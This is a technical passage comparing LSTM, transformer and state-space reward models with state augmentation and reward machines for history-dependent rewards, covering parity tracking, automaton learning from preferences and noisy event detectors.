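An LSTM does the same amount of computation at every step. Attention compares each new step with all the earlier ones, so its total computation grows with the square of the trajectory's length. A trajectory of 100 steps needs about 5,000 comparisons, while one of 10,000 steps needs about 50 million.

The extra work of attending to earlier inputs hardly matters for short trajectories. With vectors of 256 numbers, a standard transformer layer does about 790,000 multiplications per input, plus about 500 for each earlier input. Attending to earlier inputs becomes the larger part of the work only after about 1,500 inputs. An LSTM layer of the same width does about 520,000 multiplications per input, regardless of trajectory length.

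The difference in memory appears sooner because the attention layer stores 512 numbers for every earlier input, while the LSTM stores 512 in total.

The Preference Transformer limits both computational demands by using only the last 100 steps, but it must reread up to 100 steps to compute each reward.

Attention has an advantage in training because it can process all the steps of a segment at once, while an LSTM must process them one by one. On segments of 100 steps, neither takes much computation. Kim and colleagues trained their transformer on 1,000 comparisons in under ten minutes on one graphics processor, while training the agent took about an hour.

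### Keeping track of a switch

Some rewards depend on a long series of changes, each acting on the result of the one before. The simplest example is a switch that turns a light on or off with each press. To determine whether the light is on, a model has to compute whether the number of presses so far is odd or even, a problem known as parity.

One LSTM cell can do this. Let p be 1 when the agent presses the switch and 0 otherwise. The gates are the same as in the hand-built Key cell, but the candidate now depends on the cell's previous output h:

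forget gate = σ(10 − 20p), input gate = σ(20p − 10), candidate = tanh(−10h)

The cell starts at −1, which means off. It keeps its value until a press, which replaces −1 with 1 or 1 with −1. The same rule works after three presses or three thousand, because every press restores the value to almost exactly 1 or −1.

Attention has no running value to flip at each press. If it weights all steps equally, it can compute the fraction of steps with a press. After 100 steps, the light is off if this fraction is 0.50, on if it is 0.51 and off if it is 0.52. A later layer has to turn these differences of 0.01 into alternating answers, and after 1,000 steps the differences are ten times smaller.

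*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) describes parity as easy to build into an ordinary recurrent network. A transformer can represent parity in principle but rarely learns it, because a small change in the weights ruins the solution.

Some things are harder to track than switches. Suppose a robot repeatedly swaps two of five cups, and the evaluator cares about the final order of all five. The cups have 120 possible orders, and each swap changes the current one. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) lists following a chess game and working out the result of Python code as problems of the same kind. It proves, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve such problems for sequences of every length. In its experiments, such transformers failed to learn the task, while a simple recurrent network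 learned it with one layer.

A transformer with enough layers can still handle sequences of limited length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to predict the order of three or five objects after each shuffle. The training data was 900,000 sequences of 100 shuffles. Tests suggest that the models learned one of two methods. The first combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, and so on, so 100 shuffles take only seven rounds. The second also uses whether the overall shuffle is odd or even.

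These models trained on 900,000 sequences labeled with the correct answer after every shuffle. A reward model gets far less supervision, typically a few hundred or a few thousand labels on whole segments or trajectories. The Preference Transformer also had only one causal layer in its main experiments, so it could not do seven rounds of combining.

None of the comparisons between LSTM and transformer reward models described above includes a task like this. The closest task is Early and colleagues' push-switch test, but they didn't test attention.

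### Linear recurrent networks

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are an attempt to combine the small memory of an LSTM with the fast training of a transformer. Their basic update is

hₜ₊₁ = aₜhₜ + bₜ

The network computes aₜ and bₜ from the current input alone, while an LSTM's gates and candidate also depend on the previous output. Without this dependence, the update is linear in h, so a program can compute all steps of a sequence in parallel.

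Many of these models don't allow aₜ to be negative, so they can't track a switch indefinitely. Suppose the agent presses the switch at every step, so that aₜ and bₜ stay constant. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the memory goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. After enough presses, the computer can no longer distinguish an odd number of presses from an even one. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* proves that this happens to every such model with limited numerical precision. With a = −1 and b = 0, however, a memory that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

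The five cups are too hard even for some models that could follow a switch. The proof in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* covers both transformers and the common types of state-space model. In the paper's experiments, the type used in Mamba failed where a simple recurrent network succeeded. A reward model built on a state-space model of this kind would have a running memory like an LSTM's, but might not be able to update it in the same ways.

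Newer linear networks can avoid some of these limits. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the shuffling problem into short programs that rearrange variables and sometimes print their values. Linear recurrent networks designed to track state did well on these programs, but transformers still failed.

But the linear networks could do worse than non-linear ones when some actions were hidden and the network only occasionally received the true state. A reward model could face the same difficulty if its inputs don't show whether pressing the switch worked. An LSTM is non-linear, so a faster linear network may not be able to replace it.

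### Reward models that read text

Reward models for chatbots are usually language models with an extra layer that produces a score. They read the whole conversation through causal attention, so an answer's score can depend on anything the user said earlier. Kim and colleagues say these models use transformers because a single piece of text reveals only part of the situation. The same kind of model can score an agent that acts through text, for example by reading a record of all its commands and their results.

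For much of this work, the model needs to look things up. If the user asked for a short answer ten messages ago, attention can retrieve that request directly. Checking a record of many file changes is more like tracking the cups, because the model may have to follow a long series of renamings to judge whether the agent deleted the right file. The experiments with shuffles and code suggest that transformers are more likely to make mistakes there. If the record also lists the files after each change, the model can look up the latest list instead.

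## When can the memory be written into the state instead?

In the Key task, the designer knows what the agent has to remember. The designer can therefore add a bit to the state that shows whether the agent has the key, rather than train an LSTM to work this out from labels. This technique, called state augmentation, requires a designer who knows which facts matter and a program that can detect them.

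### Memory variables chosen by people

Each of the five tasks that Early and colleagues built has a suitable variable:

| Task | Added variable | Update at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Key flag | Becomes 1 in the key zone, otherwise stays the same |
| Timer | Step count | Goes up by 1 |
| Moving | Treasure's position and direction | Position changes by 0.02, direction reverses at the edges |
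| Charger | Charge | Goes up by 0.02 in the charging zone, to a maximum of 1 |
| Lunar Lander | Steps spent on the landing pad | Goes up by 1 on the pad, to a maximum of 50 |

An added variable h has to meet two conditions. Together with the current state and action, it must determine the reward, and a program must be able to update it from its old value and the current step. If both hold, the enlarged problem is Markovian. Whatever happened before step t, the probability of the next enlarged state (s′, h′) is

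P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) if h′ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ), and 0 otherwise

and the reward is

R(sₜ, aₜ, δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ))

Both expressions depend only on sₜ, hₜ and aₜ, so earlier history makes no difference once we know the enlarged state and the action. The argument also works if h affects the next state, for example because the key opens a door. The first expression then contains P(s′ | sₜ, hₜ, aₜ) instead.

The update condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an evaluator cares about a robot's average speed so far. If the average is 4 and the robot now moves at speed 10, the new average is 6 after two earlier steps but 5 after five. The designer therefore has to include both the average and the number of steps in the state.

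Augmentation helps the reward model as well as the agent. With the key flag in the state, the correct reward depends only on the current state and action, so the designer can train a standard reward model on the evaluator's labels, without an LSTM. The designer has to know that the key might matter, but doesn't need to know how much the evaluator values the treasure.

### A window of recent steps

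A designer who doesn't know which events matter can add the last few steps to the state instead. This is enough for quantities such as speed, which a program can compute from two consecutive positions. Reward models for Atari games often receive several frames at once for this reason.

A short window fails when the important event happened before the window began. Suppose the state in the Key task includes the last ten positions. Without noise, the agent needs four steps to go from the top of the key zone to the bottom of the treasure zone. The visit to the key zone then drops out of the window after the agent's first six steps in the treasure zone, even though the agent still has the key.

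If a designer gave a reward whenever the window included the key zone, the agent would learn to shuttle between the two zones. Each round trip takes 13 steps and earns a reward on six of them, so the agent would spend more than half its time on unnecessary trips.

A window of positions doesn't solve the Timer task either. An agent that stands still in the treasure zone has the same window at step 40 as at step 60, although the reward has changed from −1 to +1.

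A longer window can contain the right event, but most of what it stores is irrelevant.

### How small can the memory be?

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows when a smaller state can replace a full history. Two histories count as equivalent if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they stay equivalent after any shared next step. If preferences are consistent over time and meet some technical conditions, merging equivalent histories produces the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation.

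The theorem is about someone choosing how much to consume while outside conditions change on their own, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that moves around a square. But a similar test that considers only future rewards gives the expected answer there. In the Key task, two histories that end at the same position are equivalent when the agent has the key in both or in neither. In the Charger task, they are equivalent when the charge is the same.

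A designer can use the test to find missing variables by asking whether two different pasts could ever lead to different judgements of the same future. The test is harder to use as a learning method because it requires the decision maker's preferences after every possible history, and a set of labels covers only a few of these histories.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite list of memory states with rules for moving between them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed the idea in 2018 and describe it in *Reward Machines* (2020). The designer chooses a set of named events, such as "in the key zone", and writes a labelling function, a program that detects which of them occur at each step. The machine then moves to its next state and produces a reward.

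The Key task needs two machine states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | In the key zone | Has key | 0 |
| No key | Anything else | No key | 0 |
| Has key | In the treasure zone | Has key | 1 |
| Has key | Anything else | Has key | 0 |

The machine state is an added variable that meets both conditions, so the reward is Markovian for an agent that observes this state. A machine can also have final states that end the episode. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office, and the episode ends without a reward if the robot breaks a decoration on the way.

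In the general form, each machine state has its own reward function of the environment's state and action, instead of a single number for each event. The Moving task needs this because whether the agent is in the treasure zone depends on where the zone is. The zone takes 80 steps to move across the square and back, so a machine with 80 states can track it. Each state has the reward function for one position and direction of the zone.

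The Charger task needs 51 states, one for each level of charge from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. A finite list is enough only because the charge has a maximum and always rises by the same amount. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that no reward machine can count without limit. If the charge rose by an amount that depended on the agent's exact distance from the charger, it could take any value between 0 and 1, and a finite list of levels could only approximate it. A designer could still add the charge to the state as an ordinary number. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) describes a compromise, a machine with counters.

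### Writing tasks in temporal logic

Drawing a machine by hand becomes tedious when a task has many parts. Linear temporal logic lets the designer write a formula instead, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". The coffee task becomes

always (no broken decoration) and eventually (coffee, and from then on eventually office)

A program can translate such a formula into a finite-state machine and reward the agent when the machine reaches a success state. The formula describes how the episode should unfold, whereas the logic that Bacchus and colleagues used describes what has already happened.

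Formulas suit tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. For graded rewards, the designer needs several formulas with different values, or has to write the machine directly. Some machines also have no equivalent formula. For example, a machine with only two states can track whether a switch has been pressed an odd or even number of times, but linear temporal logic can't express this.

Toro Icarte and colleagues favour letting designers write the task in whichever formal language suits them and then translating it into a reward machine, so learning algorithms have to handle only one format.

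### Reusing each experience

An agent can treat the machine state as part of its input, but it learns faster if training also uses the machine's rules. After each real step, the program can work out the reward and next machine state for every machine state the agent might have been in, and add the results as extra experiences.

Suppose the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and earns no reward. Under the machine's rules, the same step would have earned 1 with the key, so the program stores that experience too. The agent can then learn that the treasure is worth reaching with the key before it has ever found the key.

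This works only if the machine state doesn't affect where the agent goes. If the key also opened a door, for example, it would be wrong to store a collision with the closed door as if the agent had the key. Researchers use reward machines as memory in partially observable environments, but they can't reuse experience this way without checking the condition.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the reuse of experience on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, and earned 1,000 points per lap, minus a small penalty for using force. Over 20 runs, agents that reused experience averaged nine laps by the end of training. A method that learned a separate policy for each move between machine states averaged about six, because the robot learned to reach each point at full speed and overshot it.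 An agent that received the machine state but used a standard algorithm did no better than random, even after 30 million steps.

The advantage depends on the task. When the robot had to pass four points in order and earned a reward only at a fifth, reuse helped in some runs but was unreliable. The method with separate policies did best because it gave the robot a reward at every point. Reuse also takes more computation because it creates one experience per machine state. It raised the average running time from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds on a small grid task, and from 3.1 to 3.4 hours on a task with a neural network.

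A program could try something similar with an LSTM reward model by processing a stored step again from a different hidden state, but it would have to choose hidden states that can occur at that position. In the Key task, Early and colleagues found that their best model's hidden states also reflected the agent's horizontal position, so swapping them between steps could produce combinations that never happen. None of the experiments described here tried reprocessing steps in this way.

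### Learning the machine from data

Someone who can name the relevant events may still not know the rules that connect them. In that case, a program can record each episode's sequence of events and whether the agent succeeded, then search for a small finite-state machine that fits all the records. If a later episode contradicts the machine, the program searches again.

The number of possible machines grows very quickly with the number of states and events, and *FORM* (2025) warns that learning one soon becomes infeasible. Eight events that can each occur or not give 256 combinations, and the machine needs a rule for every combination in every state.

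The search is easier if the program can query a teacher. The classic algorithm, L\*, queries the teacher for the correct output after particular sequences. In the Key task, a visit to the treasure earns 0 at the start of an episode and 1 after a visit to the key zone, so the machine needs a different state for each situation. Visiting the key zone a second time changes no later reward, so it doesn't need another state. When the program has a complete machine, it submits it to the teacher, which either confirms that the machine is correct or supplies a counterexample.

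An agent in an ordinary environment has no such teacher. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the agent has to make a sequence happen to learn about it, and that nobody can confirm that the machine is correct. The agent learns of a mistake only when an episode contradicts the machine.

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L\* to a teacher who compares two sequences instead of scoring each one. The algorithm, REMAP, fills its table with unknown values and treats two values as equal if the teacher has no preference between their sequences. A constraint solver then finds numbers that fit all the comparisons. For the two-event Key task, if no counterexample is longer than three steps, the paper's worst-case formula gives 225 sequences to compare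 and four complete machines to check.

On 14 grid tasks, REMAP always found the correct machine when the teacher could check a proposed machine exactly. When the teacher could only test random sequences, REMAP succeeded more often if the teacher tested more of them.

This is encouraging, but the teacher was a program with the correct machine, and human evaluators would differ from it in three ways:

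- The teacher never makes a mistake, and REMAP depends on this. One careless answer can make the constraints impossible to satisfy.
- After rejecting a machine, the teacher gives the exact reward for the counterexample.
- The teacher compares the reward at the end of each sequence, not the total. If an agent collects the key, spends ten steps in the treasure zone and then leaves, the last reward is 0. The teacher would rank this trajectory no higher than one that earned nothing.

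REMAP therefore doesn't directly solve the problem of learning from preferences between whole trajectories.

Other researchers learn reward machines from behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) starts from incomplete information about an optimal policy, without access to the rewards or the machine states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also do without event labels, and reduce the data needed by letting the learner request extensions of particular trajectories. They demonstrate this on grid worlds. If the method works on larger problems, it would share the main attraction of an LSTM, which is that designers don't have to name the events in advance.

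### When the event detector makes mistakes

Most work on reward machines assumes that the labelling function is always right. In practice it may be a camera or a trained classifier, and the effect of a single mistake can last for the rest of the episode. Suppose a key detector gives a false alarm once in 1,000 steps on average. If the agent never goes near the key, there is still a 9.5% chance that the machine is in the "has key" state after 100 steps, and it has no rule for moving back.

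*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) keeps a probability for each machine state instead of choosing one. If a detector gives a 65% chance that the agent has just picked up coffee, about 65% of the probability moves to the "has coffee" state and the rest stays where it was. The agent receives these probabilities as part of its input. The method also learns the machine by looking for simple rules that fit most of the recorded episodes, so it can ignore records that are probably wrong.

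The tests used three delivery and navigation tasks in a grid and three tasks in which the agent must touch moving balls in a certain order. The detector for the first required event was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In most cases, agents with a learned machine did about as well as agents with a correct hand-written one. A method that learned the machine without allowing for noise usually did well with perfect detectors but much worse with imperfect ones.

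Parac and colleagues also trained agents that used their own LSTM as memory instead of a machine. These agents never reliably solved the grid tasks, even with perfect detectors. They learned two of the ball tasks more slowly and made no progress on the third.

This is fairly good evidence that a machine is a better memory for an agent that has to learn from rare rewards. The agents with machines also received bonuses for progress, which the LSTM agents didn't, but the bonuses don't explain the whole gap, because on the coffee task agents with a learned machine reached a similar final score without them. The result isn't evidence against LSTM reward models, which learn what to remember from labelled trajectories before the agent starts training.

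With 80% accurate detectors, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. The program needs some error-free records of success to find the right machine, and these become rarer as the sequence gets longer. Even ignoring false alarms, five detections that are each correct 80% of the time are all correct in only about a third of cases.

### How machines compare with LSTMs

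The two approaches tolerate different kinds of noise. Parac and colleagues assume that the program always receives correct information about whether the agent completed the task, so their method allows for bad detectors but not for wrong labels from an evaluator. Early and colleagues instead gave their LSTMs exact positions and found that the models tolerated a substantial share of wrong return labels.

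The amount of data is harder to compare because the methods start with different information. The worst case for the machine is 225 sequences, but its designer has already reduced every position to two events. Early and colleagues used 5,000 labelled trajectories, and their models had to learn where the key zone was from returns alone.

Returns and preferences over whole trajectories also suit an LSTM's training method better. A small change to a weight usually changes the predicted return slightly, so the model can improve gradually. Redirecting one transition in a machine can change many returns at once, and there is no gradient to guide the choice of transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that progress on problems such as noisy detectors may require a version of the machine that gradient methods can train.

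State machines are much easier to check than LSTMs. In the two-state Key machine, the only way into the "has key" state is to visit the key zone, so the agent can't earn a reward without going there. You can prove this by reading the machine's transition table. An LSTM has no such table, so Early and colleagues could only test theirs on chosen trajectories.

However, the proof covers only the machine's rules. It doesn't show that the detectors work or that the evaluator wanted this behaviour. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can exploit a badly designed reward machine, as it can any badly designed reward.

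### Combining the two

A designer can specify the part of the memory they understand and leave the rest to be learned from data. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest having a person specify the reward machine's states and transitions, then learning the reward for each state from demonstrations. These rewards could also be learned from preference labels. An LSTM could run alongside the machine to track anything the designer left out.

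Another option is to train an LSTM first and then extract a machine from it. Hsiung and colleagues mention that automaton learning could make preference models easier to interpret. A trained LSTM is a convenient teacher for L\* because a program can run it on any sequence and round its predicted reward to the nearest allowed value. For the Key task, the program would first have to turn each event into a position in the right zone.

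The program can't use the LSTM to confirm directly that the extracted machine is correct, so it has to compare the machine's outputs with the LSTM's on random sequences. Hsiung and colleagues give a formula for the number of sequences needed. To be 95% sure that the final machine disagrees with the LSTM on at most 1% of sequences, the program needs 369 sequences to check the first machine it proposes and 577 to check the fourth.

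The remaining 1% can matter a great deal. If each event is equally likely to be the key zone, the treasure zone or neither, a random sequence of ten events consists entirely of treasure visits about once in 59,000 attempts. So the extracted machine would probably look perfect even if the LSTM made the mistake Early and colleagues found, rewarding an agent for waiting in the treasure zone without the key. A designer who uses the machine to explain the LSTM would miss this mistake. If the machine instead replaces the LSTM in providing rewards, the mistake disappears, because the machine has no rule that counts waiting as having the key.
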